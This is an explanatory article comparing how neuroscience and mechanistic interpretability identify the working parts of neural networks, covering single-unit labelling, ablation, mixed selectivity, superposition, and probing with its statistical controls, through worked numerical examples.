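# How neuroscience and AI interpretability find the working parts of neural networks

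## What the methods take apart and what they can measure

Neuroscience and mechanistic interpretability both try to work out how a network of many simple elements does something that no single element can do, such as recognising a face or finishing a sentence. Neuroscientists study brains. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that took its present form around 2020, studies trained artificial neural networks, especially the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Both fields usually try to divide the network into parts that a person can understand and then show by experiment what each part does.

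The people who build artificial networks mostly don't know how the networks work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is because engineers specify how a model learns, but not what it learns.

### Neurons and units

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. Thousands of other neurons may connect to it, and their signals push the voltage across its membrane up or down. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels along its output fibre, the axon. A neuron's spikes look much alike but vary in number and timing. The axon ends in synapses, the junctions to other cells. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more likely to fire (an excitatory synapse) or less likely (an inhibitory one). Synapses also differ in strength and change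 with experience.

A unit, the smallest element of an artificial network that has an activation, is a much simplified version of this. It multiplies each input by a number, the weight of that connection, then adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function to produce a single number, its activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from earlier ones. Training adjusts the weights over many examples, in whichever direction improves the output. AI papers often call units "neurons", which can be confusing in a text that also discusses real neurons.

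Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, a course page, works through a layer of three units that receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first unit has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its weighted sum is 0.67. The second has −1.22, −0.03 and 3.05, which gives 1.57. The third has −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, which gives a negative sum. The layer then applies ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the three activations are 0.67, 1.57 and 0.

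That list is the layer's activity pattern for this input. Researchers treat such a pattern as a point in a space with one axis per element, so here the space has three axes. For a brain, the list might hold the spike counts of 200 recorded neurons. Suppose a final unit adds up the three activations, and its output, 2.24, is the network's behaviour. A component is any part that someone proposes as a piece of the explanation, and in a network this small the units are the obvious candidates. Ablation means removing or silencing a component and observing the change in behaviour. Setting the second unit to zero cuts the output from 2.24 to 0.67, while ablating the third changes nothing. A circuit is a set of components and the connections through which they jointly carry out a computation. For this input, the circuit consists of the first two units and their connections.

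If the inputs are instead 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the activity pattern becomes 0.40, 0 and 0, and ablating the second unit no longer has any effect. The third unit is inactive in both cases. A recording alone can't show whether some other input would activate it, but we can tell from its weights. All three are negative, so the unit can never become active if its inputs come from another ReLU layer, because that layer's outputs are never negative.

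### Inside a transformer

Today's language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which may be words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and every later layer adds something to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez and colleagues write the two steps of layer $\ell$ like this, leaving out a rescaling operation called layer normalisation:

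$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at all token positions, Attn is the attention block and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of ordinary units. Both steps are additions, so the stream after any layer equals the starting vectors plus everything the blocks have added so far.

An attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel and move information from one token position to another. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how they do this. A head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for that position and every earlier one. Positions whose keys match the query more closely get larger weights, and the weights add up to one. The head then mixes the values in those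 proportions and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the residual stream at the current position. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, the vector for "bat" might start out with features of both sport and animals, then lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The MLP block handles each position separately. It feeds the vector into a large set of units and adds their combined output back to the stream.

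Because everything goes through one shared sum, a head in an early layer can supply input directly to a component many layers later. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) therefore treats the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a sparse part of that graph responsible for a given behaviour. The nodes are commonly attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but some researchers use single units or features (directions in activation space proposed to stand for one property of the input or of the computation). The architecture only partly determines what should count as a component. Each unit in an MLP block is a natural candidate because it has its own nonlinear function, but a single axis of the residual stream is arbitrary, since rotating all the axes together and adjusting the weights to match would leave the computation unchanged.

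### What researchers can measure

Brain researchers have no such graph, and each of their instruments measures a different part of what they want to know. Electrodes pick up the voltage changes that nearby spikes cause, and software sorts the spikes by shape to estimate which neuron fired each one. Calcium imaging relies on the calcium that flows into a neuron when it spikes. Experimenters give neurons a protein that glows in the presence of calcium and film them through a microscope. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the change in blood oxygen that follows local activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Electron microscopy uses dead tissue, which technicians cut into extremely thin slices. Software and human proofreaders then trace each neuron from slice to slice to produce a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them.

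The values for the brain methods in this table are typical ones, and specialised equipment does better on some of them.

| Method | What it samples | How finely | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | Spikes of neurons close to the recording sites, from one cell to a few thousand | Single cells, to a fraction of a millisecond | Nearly all other neurons, cells that rarely fire, and usually cell type and wiring |
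| Calcium imaging | Glow of hundreds to many thousands of neurons in the field of view | Single cells, at a few to some tens of frames a second | Exact spike times, many isolated spikes, and tissue too deep for the microscope |
| fMRI | Blood oxygen across a whole living brain, usually human | Voxels 2 to 3 mm wide, each holding hundreds of thousands of neurons; one image every second or two | Single cells, spikes, and rapid changes, which the slow blood response blurs |
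| Electron microscopy | Every neuron and synapse in a block of preserved tissue | A few nanometres within each slice | All activity; synaptic strength, except as a guess from size and shape |
| Artificial network: recording | Activation of every unit for any input | Exact | No activation, though the numbers come without labels |
| Artificial network: weights | Every connection, with its sign and strength | Exact | What any of the connections is for |
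| Artificial network: reruns | The same network on the same or an altered input, as often as wanted | Repeatable once the researcher fixes any randomness | How a separately trained network would behave |

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that a neuron's spikes can differ even between identical experiments, so a neuroscientist needs repeated trials to learn what a single run of an artificial network can show. Chris Olah, a founder of the AI company Anthropic and of much of this research, adds in his essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that researchers can all study the same artificial neurons. He and his collaborators all know unit 447 in layer 4c of the image network InceptionV1 as a car detector, whereas a neuroscientist who reports an interesting cell will soon lose access to it, and colleagues elsewhere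 can never record from it. Artificial networks can also have fewer distinct units to study. InceptionV1 applies the same weights at every place in the image, and by Olah's count its early vision layers contain only about 1,000 distinct units, compared with some 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human cortex.

Olah says he knows little about neuroscience, but he is plainly right about access. That access depends on having the model's weights, so a company that offers its model only through an API, an interface that takes inputs and returns outputs, gives outside researchers almost none. Even researchers who have the weights must still work out how the model's parts connect. Researchers had been studying transformer circuits for years before *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) charted the connections among all the heads and units of whole models, which the paper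 claims to be the first to do.

Brains have divisions that artificial networks lack. Neurons fall into cell types, which differ in shape, chemistry and active genes, and experimenters can often target one type without affecting its neighbours. Brains also have anatomical regions. Two examples from He and colleagues are the fusiform face area, which responds selectively to faces, and a set of areas specialised for language. Investigators can find these in roughly the same place in different people. A transformer has layers and heads, but its designers lay them out as near-identical copies with no assigned job. If someone retrains InceptionV1 from a different random start, nothing ensures that unit 447 will become a car detector. The brain's divisions help researchers, but chemical signals called neuromodulators complicate their work by making one circuit perform different functions at different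 times. Standard transformers have no close counterpart to this.

### How the fields came to share methods

Ideas have passed between the two fields since long before the term "mechanistic interpretability" was in use. Barez and colleagues trace the study of what units represent to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on concepts distributed across many units. The sparse autoencoders that now extract features from language models come directly from sparse coding, which vision researchers developed in the 1990s. AI researchers also adopted representational similarity analysis from brain imaging. In the 2010s, many neuroscientists borrowed from AI in turn, training networks on tasks such as object recognition and comparing the layers with successive stages of sensory processing in the brain.

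The circuits programme gave interpretability its present form. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that researchers could find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between units. Much of the early work appeared on blogs and forums, apart from the rest of the field, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that language-processing researchers accused the newcomers of rediscovering methods already known in language processing. Researchers on vision networks also followed much the same path that brain researchers had taken decades before. They began with units that seemed to detect one thing, found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance, and moved on to studying populations of units and using interventions.

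More recently, in March 2026, Olah gave a keynote by video link to COSYNE, the main conference in computational neuroscience, and directly asked the audience to help study language models. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a blog post by one attendee, reports his argument that these models are easier to study than brains, so failing to understand them would bode badly for neuroscience. The attendee agreed but thought the argument missed the point of the conference, because many of those present wanted to understand animals, even if other things were easier to study.

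### What a result can establish

Easy access to a network's internals has made it easier to repeat the old mistake of finding something in a network and claiming to have found how the network works. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two fields' experience with this mistake and separates several claims that people often confuse. The claims can be ordered so that each is stronger than the one before.

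1. The information is present. Researchers can read the category of an object that a person is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system.
2. The system uses the information. Only some of those parts carry category information that predicts how the person then sorts the object, and even that is a correlation until someone changes the information and sees the behaviour change.
3. The component has a specific role. In the three-unit network, the fall from 2.24 to 0.67 fits a second unit that passes on the third input and equally one that weighs the third input against the first, but only the latter would go silent, as it did, at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.
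4. The roles are organised in a specific way. Activity in a mouse's premotor cortex recovered after experimenters briefly silenced one side during planning, but not after they silenced both, which suggests two partly redundant halves that can restore each other.
5. The account survives changes of condition. Circuits in language models have kept much the same algorithm across training and model size while the particular components that carry it out changed.

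Hu and colleagues allow for studies that address only one or two of these claims, and for a failure at the fifth to send researchers back to the start with a different idea of what the components are. Hu and colleagues argue from selected examples and do not test whether people who follow their principles reach better explanations. The distinctions between the claims are still valid, because in each case a result can satisfy one claim and fail the next.

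For all five, what researchers find depends partly on how they measure it. Activation patching, for instance, replaces a component's activation with its value from another input, and it can give different results depending on how researchers alter the input. The choice of component is also a hypothesis in each case. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode what an animal's task required after excluding every neuron with a clear preference of its own, so a search limited to such neurons would have missed information.

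## Testing whether a single cell or unit is the component

The oldest hypothesis in both fields is that the components are single cells or units. To test it, researchers present many inputs and record how strongly the cell responds to each. They plot the average response against one property of the input, such as the angle of a bar, to get a tuning curve. In vision, they also map the receptive field, the region of the visual field where a stimulus changes the cell's firing. They then find or build the input that produces the strongest response and give the cell a label such as "vertical edges". Finally, they check whether the label predicts the cell's responses to new inputs, since without this check it only describes the responses to the first set.

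### Edges, faces and optimised images

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel set the pattern for such tests around 1960, when they recorded from cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. Spots of light had little effect on many of the cells. Then one cell fired vigorously as they slid a glass slide into the projector, and they worked out that it was responding to the faint moving line cast on the screen by the slide's edge. The cell fired most for lines at one angle and less as they rotated the line away from it. They called cells simple if the line also had to be at a particular place, and complex if a line at the right angle worked anywhere in the cell's receptive field.

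In the 1970s Charles Gross and his colleagues described cells in the temporal lobe of macaques that fired more to faces than to anything else they tried. Nobody can show a monkey every possible object, so the cells might have responded more to something untested. The face that drives a cell hardest can also mislead researchers about what the cell encodes. Le Chang and Doris Tsao reported in 2017 that many face cells fire in proportion to a face's position along one axis of facial shape and appearance. Two faces that look quite different get about the same response if they share a position on that axis, so such a cell doesn't detect a particular person. Face cells do matter to behaviour, and Hu and colleagues cite lesion, inactivation and stimulation studies that tie them to face perception.

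More recent experiments construct the image that most excites a neuron instead of searching for it. In 2019 Edgar Walker and colleagues recorded from the primary visual cortex of mice viewing natural images and trained an artificial network, now often called a digital twin, to predict each neuron's response. They adjusted an image until the predicted response peaked, then showed it to the mouse while recording from the same neuron. The optimised images drove the neurons more strongly than control images did. Many contained corners or checkerboard-like patterns, where the textbook account predicted a patch of stripes. The same year, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a similar method in monkeys, in a middle stage of visual processing called area V4, and made recording sites respond more strongly than they had to any natural image in the set.

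These tests are strong because a wrong model of the cell would usually produce an image that doesn't drive the cell as predicted. But they show only what drives the cell most. An image at the peak of the tuning curve gives little information about the slopes, where most of the cell's everyday responses lie.

### The same procedure on artificial units

For an artificial unit, researchers can skip the twin and optimise the image on the network itself. This is feature visualisation. Starting from random noise, a program computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation $a_u$, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. It searches for

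$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x \big[a_u(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

where $x$ is the image, $R$ is a penalty on images that look like noise and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the result is often a static-like pattern that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a person.

Barez and colleagues trace this line of work to a 2014 study that found that the image classifier AlexNet detected edges in its early layers and more complex patterns in its deeper ones. Others manually inspected networks trained on text and found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. From 2017, Olah and his collaborators published images optimised to activate units in InceptionV1 and argued that many of these units represented something recognisable.

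Their most careful case was a family of curve detectors in one early layer of that network, and few labels for single units have been tested as thoroughly. Nick Cammarata and colleagues (2020) drew artificial curves at different angles and radii and plotted tuning curves, much as Hubel and Wiesel had done. As a curve rotated away from one unit's preferred angle, that unit's activation fell and its neighbour's rose. The team also hand-labelled hundreds of photographs drawn from the full range of one unit's activations, not only the highest.

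Testing every unit by hand takes too long, so Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, automated the labelling with a method called Network Dissection. They studied VGG-16, an image network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. A unit in such a network has an activation at every position $p$ of an image $x$. For each unit they set a threshold $t_u$ that its activation exceeds at only 1% of positions, and treated the positions above it as the unit's region. A separate program marked where each of 1,825 concepts appeared. The score is the overlap between the unit's region and the concept's region, divided by the area that the two cover together:

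$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{P\big[s_c(x,p) \wedge a_u(x,p) > t_u\big]}{P\big[s_c(x,p) \vee a_u(x,p) > t_u\big]}$$

where $s_c$ is true at positions that show concept $c$. Each unit takes the label of its highest-scoring concept, and the researchers dropped matches below 4%.

A unit can pass the test with a low overlap score. Unit 150 earned the label "airplane" with an overlap of 9.0%. The score is low partly because the program that marks objects in the images has an average overlap of only 23.4% with human labels for objects. Bau and colleagues found better evidence in a different collection of photographs, where a simple threshold on the unit's peak activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The network had learned to detect airplanes without airplane labels, while being trained to sort airfields, hangars and other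 scenes.

### Mixed selectivity and polysemantic units

Many cells are hard to label this way because their response to one thing depends on another. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. On recognition trials, the monkey then saw a second sequence and indicated whether it matched the first. On recall trials, it saw three pictures together and had to pick out the original two in the right order. A classically selective neuron responds to one aspect of the task, such as whether the trial tests recall or recognition, regardless of the other aspects. A neuron with mixed selectivity responds to combinations of aspects, so it might fire for a certain picture only if that picture came first on a recall trial.

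To rule out the classical kind of selectivity, the researchers removed single cells' selectivity for an aspect of the task before decoding that aspect from the whole population. They could still decode every aspect. To see how, suppose a cell fires for picture A during recognition and for picture B during recall. Averaged over pictures, it fires equally in both tasks. But if the picture can be decoded from other cells, this cell's firing reveals the task.

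Mixing also lets simple downstream cells make distinctions they otherwise could not. For example, a readout cell may have to fire only when two pictures match. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ represent the first and second pictures, with 0 for picture A and 1 for picture B, the readout fires when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Firing for both matches requires $0 > \theta$ and $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$, which add to give $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Staying silent for both mismatches requires $w_1 \le \theta$ and $w_2 \le \theta$, which give $w_1 + w_2 \le 2\theta$, so no weights can meet both requirements. Adding a third cell that fires only when both pictures are B, so that $x_3 = x_1x_2$, solves the problem. With weights of −1, −1 and 2, the sum is 0 for each match and −1 for each mismatch, and a threshold of −0.5 separates them. The third cell helps only because its response is nonlinear. A cell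 that added $x_1$ and $x_2$ would not help, because the readout can already compute that sum.

Rigotti and colleagues measured this capacity by counting the ways a linear readout could sort the task's conditions into two groups. The logarithm of that count estimates the dimensionality of the population's activity, the number of independent ways it varies. Dimensionality was lower on trials where the monkey made a mistake, and this difference disappeared when the researchers removed the nonlinear part of the responses. This result links mixed selectivity to behaviour, but only as a correlation.

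Mixed cells are weak evidence of anything by themselves. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* reports mixed selectivity in 99.9% of the 1,000 units in a simulated network with fixed random internal connections. Mixed selectivity in the brain seems to have more structure. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, found that random wiring only partly accounts for the prefrontal data. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity*, found neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity more often in the prefrontal than in the parietal cortex of macaques, because more prefrontal cells gained selectivity as a trial went on. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* also describes classical cells in the prefrontal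 cortex, selective only for number or only for the animal's decision, alongside others that combined them.

Artificial units have a similar problem. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* classifies about 21.6% of the units in a recurrent network as selective for both the cue and the stimulus. The network was trained to judge either colour or motion, depending on the cue. Interpretability researchers worry more about polysemantic units, which respond to several things that seem unrelated. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe an InceptionV1 unit that activates for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. This differs from the mixing in Rigotti's monkeys, where the combination itself was useful. The InceptionV1 unit activates for a cat face even when there is no car in the picture, and later layers must use other units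 to distinguish cats from cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions.

### Whether selective units matter

A unit with a clean label might still contribute little. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this with an index that they adapted from neuroscience:

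$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean over all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else scores 0.5, and one that responds only to dogs scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues then ablated units one at a time and measured how much the network's performance on test images fell. In a small network that read handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was just 0.095. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed none. In a 50-layer network trained on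 ImageNet, selective units were no more important than other units. The researchers repeated the analysis with mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry information about several classes, and got much the same result.

This result seriously weakened the assumption that selective units are the important ones. It doesn't show that single units are unimportant, and Morcos and colleagues did not claim that it did. They tested selectivity for whole classes, and warned that the result might not hold for selectivity for features such as snow or fur. They also measured damage to overall performance. In a network with 365 equally common classes, removing a unit that is essential to only one class would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points.

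In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Bolei Zhou and colleagues measured how removing units affected accuracy on each class. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) summarises their finding as a few units dominating the accuracy of particular classes. Bau and colleagues then connected this to the units' labels. The four units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer whose removal most reduced accuracy on "ski resort" were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree.

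| Units removed, out of 512 | Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held across all 365 classes. The units with the clearest labels were also important to many classes, which helps explain why a class selectivity index would miss them. A snow detector is useful for ski resorts, glaciers and mountain cabins, so it isn't especially selective for any of them.

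Bau and colleagues also ran the experiment on a generator, a network that produces images, in this case of churches. Turning off the 20 units that best matched trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels, and the generator filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Turning on 20 door units added doors to walls, in a size and style that suited the building, but almost never added them to the sky or a tree. The units influence what the generator draws, but later layers suppress doors in places where they don't belong.

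Ablation can miss the role of redundant units, because if several units carry the same information, removing any one of them does nothing. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) attributes some of the conflicting results to this redundancy, including a study in which units selective for edge orientation did matter more. Instead of ablating units, Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks could do without class selectivity, and a follow-up found that reducing it made them more robust to corrupted images. But a network that has learned selective units may still use them.

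Ablation tests have supported single units as components in some networks but not in others. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a transformer that solves Sudoku-style puzzles, on boards where two squares each have only one possible digit. Fixing the unit or units for one square at their average activation cut the probability of the correct answer there by 0.59 and barely affected the other square. This is nearly the result expected if a single unit were the component. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a modified language model with readable units that separate function words such as "the" from content words. Ablating one of them changed the model's predictions by a negligible amount, less than a thousandth of a nat, because other units carried the same feature. The paper recommends ablating the feature's direction,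 which removes the feature from all of these units at once. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an intermediate case, an image classifier in which removing selected groups of filters cut accuracy from 100% to 61.7%, while removing random filters lowered it by only 3.6 points.

### Single neurons or populations

Neuroscientists have the same disagreement about brains. One side holds that an explanation of thought should name particular neurons, what each computes and how they connect. The other starts with the activity pattern of the whole population and how it changes over time. The first view is usually called Sherringtonian and the second Hopfieldian, as in CCN's conference debate *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023). Charles Sherrington explained reflexes by connections between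 cells, and John Hopfield showed how a whole network could store a memory.

The best case for treating single neurons as components comes from a task in which monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots is drifting. Neurons in area MT fire according to the direction and strength of the motion. They project to the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where many neurons fire faster as evidence accumulates and peak just before the monkey moves its eyes to answer. A model in which LIP neurons add up the difference between "left" and "right" MT neurons until they reach a threshold can account for both choices and reaction times. The model gives each part a role and predicts what should happen if an experimenter changes that part. Grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around, are also hard to dismiss as components. The view that single neurons are components is compatible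 with population codes, as long as each neuron has a definite role in them.

Supporters of the population view point out that many LIP neurons don't ramp at all, even though the accumulation is visible when researchers combine their activity. They can also cite the drop in dimensionality on Rigotti's error trials, since dimensionality is a property of the population that no single neuron has. They regard tuned cells as by-products, and grid-like units appear in some artificial networks that learn to track position. Researchers can also record different samples of neurons from an area and find much the same path through the space, which would be odd if the identity of each cell mattered.

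If any sample will do, as that last argument holds, the account can't tell an experimenter which cells to silence, and it gives the brain's very specific wiring little role in the explanation. Supporters reply that the wiring explains, at a lower level, why the population behaves as it does. Much of this dispute is about which facts count as the explanation, and recordings can't settle that. Experiments can settle part of it, but only one computation at a time. The puzzle-solving transformer has units that each commit it to an answer, while the language model with redundant units doesn't, and there is no reason to expect a brain to be more uniform.

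### Signs that a label is wrong

The most common warning sign is a label based only on the strongest responses. The top ten images for the InceptionV1 unit described above could all show cats, with cars appearing only further down the list. Sampling from the whole range of activations, as the curve-detector study did, is an easy way to catch this.

If a unit stands for windows, windows also shouldn't appear without it. In a generator of kitchen images, Bau and colleagues found a unit whose peak activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the picture would contain a large window. But the generator often drew large windows while the unit was inactive, so other units could presumably draw them too. The label "window unit" therefore describes what happens when the unit activates better than it explains how the network makes windows.

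Averaging across neurons can also hide a wrong label. Experimenters often select neurons that meet some criterion and report their mean response. *Revisiting Persistent Neuronal Activity During Covert Spatial Attention* warns that this misses most of the structure in individual cells, so a smooth average may not describe any of the neurons in it.

Finally, a unit that responds strongly may push the output away from the correct answer. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) finds that in the late layers of an image transformer, the most active features can inhibit the correct classification. Someone who labelled those features by what activates them would describe their content correctly but wrongly conclude that they support that classification.

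## Decoding a variable from activity, and predicting activity from a model

Even when no single cell has a clear label, researchers may be able to read a variable from many cells together, as Rigotti and colleagues did with the monkeys' task. To do this, they train a decoder, or probe, which is a simple classifier or regression that takes the activity as input and outputs the variable. Neuroscientists working with fMRI call this method multi-voxel pattern analysis (MVPA), and AI researchers call it probing. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) gives one definition that covers both, and traces the idea from brain studies of the early 2000s to work on artificial networks around 2016. An encoding model works in the opposite direction, predicting neural responses from properties of the stimulus or from another network's activations.

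### The shared procedure

In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues scanned people who were looking at faces, houses and other objects. They divided the scans into odd and even runs and correlated the voxel patterns between the two halves. Patterns for the same category matched much better than patterns for different categories, so the researchers could identify what a person had been looking at. Guassi Moreira and Silvers (2025), in *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, call this the oldest form of MVPA. According to He and colleagues, the method let researchers use fMRI to study what information brain activity contains, as well as where activity rises or falls.

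Most researchers now train a classifier instead of correlating halves. They label each input with the variable of interest, perhaps "animal" or "tool" for a picture, or "noun" or "verb" for a word. They record the activity pattern $h$ for each input, from the voxels of a brain region or from one layer of a network. Then they fit a linear readout on part of the data and test it on the rest:

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

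Here $W$ contains a weight for each voxel or unit, $b$ is an offset, and $g$ turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the possible labels. Fitting means choosing $W$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_i L(y_i, \hat{y}_i) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

where $L$ measures the error on training example $i$. The second term, the regularisation, penalises large weights. It matters because a scan might supply 500 voxels but only 80 trials, and with more voxels than trials a linear readout can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random. This squared penalty (ridge) spreads weight across correlated voxels. Penalising absolute values instead (lasso) sets many weights to zero, but the voxels that survive aren't necessarily the only informative ones, since lasso may keep one of several near-duplicates and drop the rest.

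Researchers usually set $\lambda$ by nested cross-validation. They might divide the data into five parts, hold one out, and try several values of $\lambda$ using further splits of the other four. They then refit with the best value, test on the held-out part, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Choosing the $\lambda$ that does best on the test data makes the reported accuracy too high. Guassi Moreira and Silvers warn that information from the test data can also leak in a less obvious way, when the analyst subtracts average responses before splitting the data.

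A classifier can pick up signals too weak to see in any one voxel. Cells in the visual cortex that respond most to the same angle are grouped in columns much narrower than a voxel, yet in 2005 Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong decoded the tilt of striped patterns from fMRI. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) credits their study with showing that this was possible. Many people assumed that the decoder was pooling slight biases from the columns inside each voxel. In 2011 Jeremy Freeman and colleagues reported that a much coarser map, spread across the visual cortex, could explain the result. Decoding accuracy is the same under either explanation, so it can't be used to choose between them.

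### Controls for accuracy

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels, refit the decoder, and repeat perhaps a thousand times to see how often chance alone matches the original accuracy. This is important for small datasets. With 20 test trials and two equally likely categories, random guessing would get 12 or more right about a quarter of the time, so 60% accuracy would mean little.

Shuffling doesn't detect a decoder that memorises. In a text, "dog" is nearly always a noun, so a probe for part of speech could identify each word and learn a list of labels. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure this. They gave each word an arbitrary label, kept that label the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Only memorising could produce a high score. They subtracted this score from the accuracy on the real task and called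 the difference selectivity, which has nothing to do with a unit's selectivity for a stimulus:

$$\text{Selectivity} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{linguistic}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

A probe that scored 97% on parts of speech and 92% on arbitrary labels would have a selectivity of only 5 points, so the 97% would be weak evidence that the network encodes parts of speech. Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing the probe with one trained on random representations.

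How far a decoding result generalises depends on which data the researchers hold out. If the same photograph of a dog appears in both training and test trials, the decoder may have learned only that photograph, so a claim about categories such as animals has to be tested on new pictures. A claim about people in general has to be tested on new people, which is harder because voxels don't line up exactly between brains. Most studies therefore train a separate decoder for each person and average the accuracies. Guassi Moreira and Silvers point out that two people with similar accuracies may have different patterns.

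They also warn that one category may evoke more activity than another. A decoder can then tell the categories apart from the overall level of activity alone, while the researcher believes it has found a rich pattern. One way to check for this is to split the pattern into independent components and add them to the decoder one at a time. If the code has several dimensions, accuracy should keep improving after the first component.

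### How powerful a decoder should be

If each stage of processing gets all its information from the stage before, no later stage can contain more information about a variable $Y$:

$$I(Y; h_{\text{later}}) \le I(Y; h_{\text{earlier}})$$

where $I$ is mutual information. So a powerful enough decoder could recognise an animal from the responses of the retina, although the retina doesn't recognise animals. Ivanova and colleagues report that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina".

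Restricting the decoder to a weighted sum tests only for information in a form that a downstream cell might use, since such a cell might compute a weighted sum too. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio found in 2016 that object categories become gradually easier to separate linearly in the deeper layers of image networks. The deeper layers can't contain more information about the picture than the earlier ones, so the improvement comes from the information's format. A linear probe can fail even when the activity contains all the information needed. In the earlier example of matching two pictures, no weighted sum of the first two cells could sort all four cases, although those cells specified both pictures completely.

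The linear rule is only a rough guess about what later stages can read. Ivanova and colleagues note that a neuron's input branches often compute nonlinear functions, as do most steps between a language model's layers. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov suggested in 2020 that researchers measure how complex a probe has to be to reach a given accuracy, instead of fixing its form in advance. Some limit on complexity is still necessary, because a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to any algorithm, according to a 2025 result by Sutter and others that Barez and colleagues cite.

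### A perfect probe for a variable that nothing uses

Suppose a small network judges whether a picture shows an animal. Let $x_1$ be 1 for an animal and $x_2$ be 1 for a colour picture, and otherwise 0. Two hidden units copy these inputs, and the output is

$$y = 1 \cdot h_1 + 0 \cdot h_2$$

A probe that reads colour from $h_2$ is right every time and passes all the controls above. But the unit's outgoing weight is zero, so removing the unit doesn't change the network's output.

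A zero weight is easy to spot, but a network's output can also be independent of a variable even when the network uses all its units. For example, if $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$, $h_2 = x_1 - x_2 + 1$ and $y = h_1 + h_2$, then $y = 2x_1 + 1$, which doesn't depend on $x_2$.

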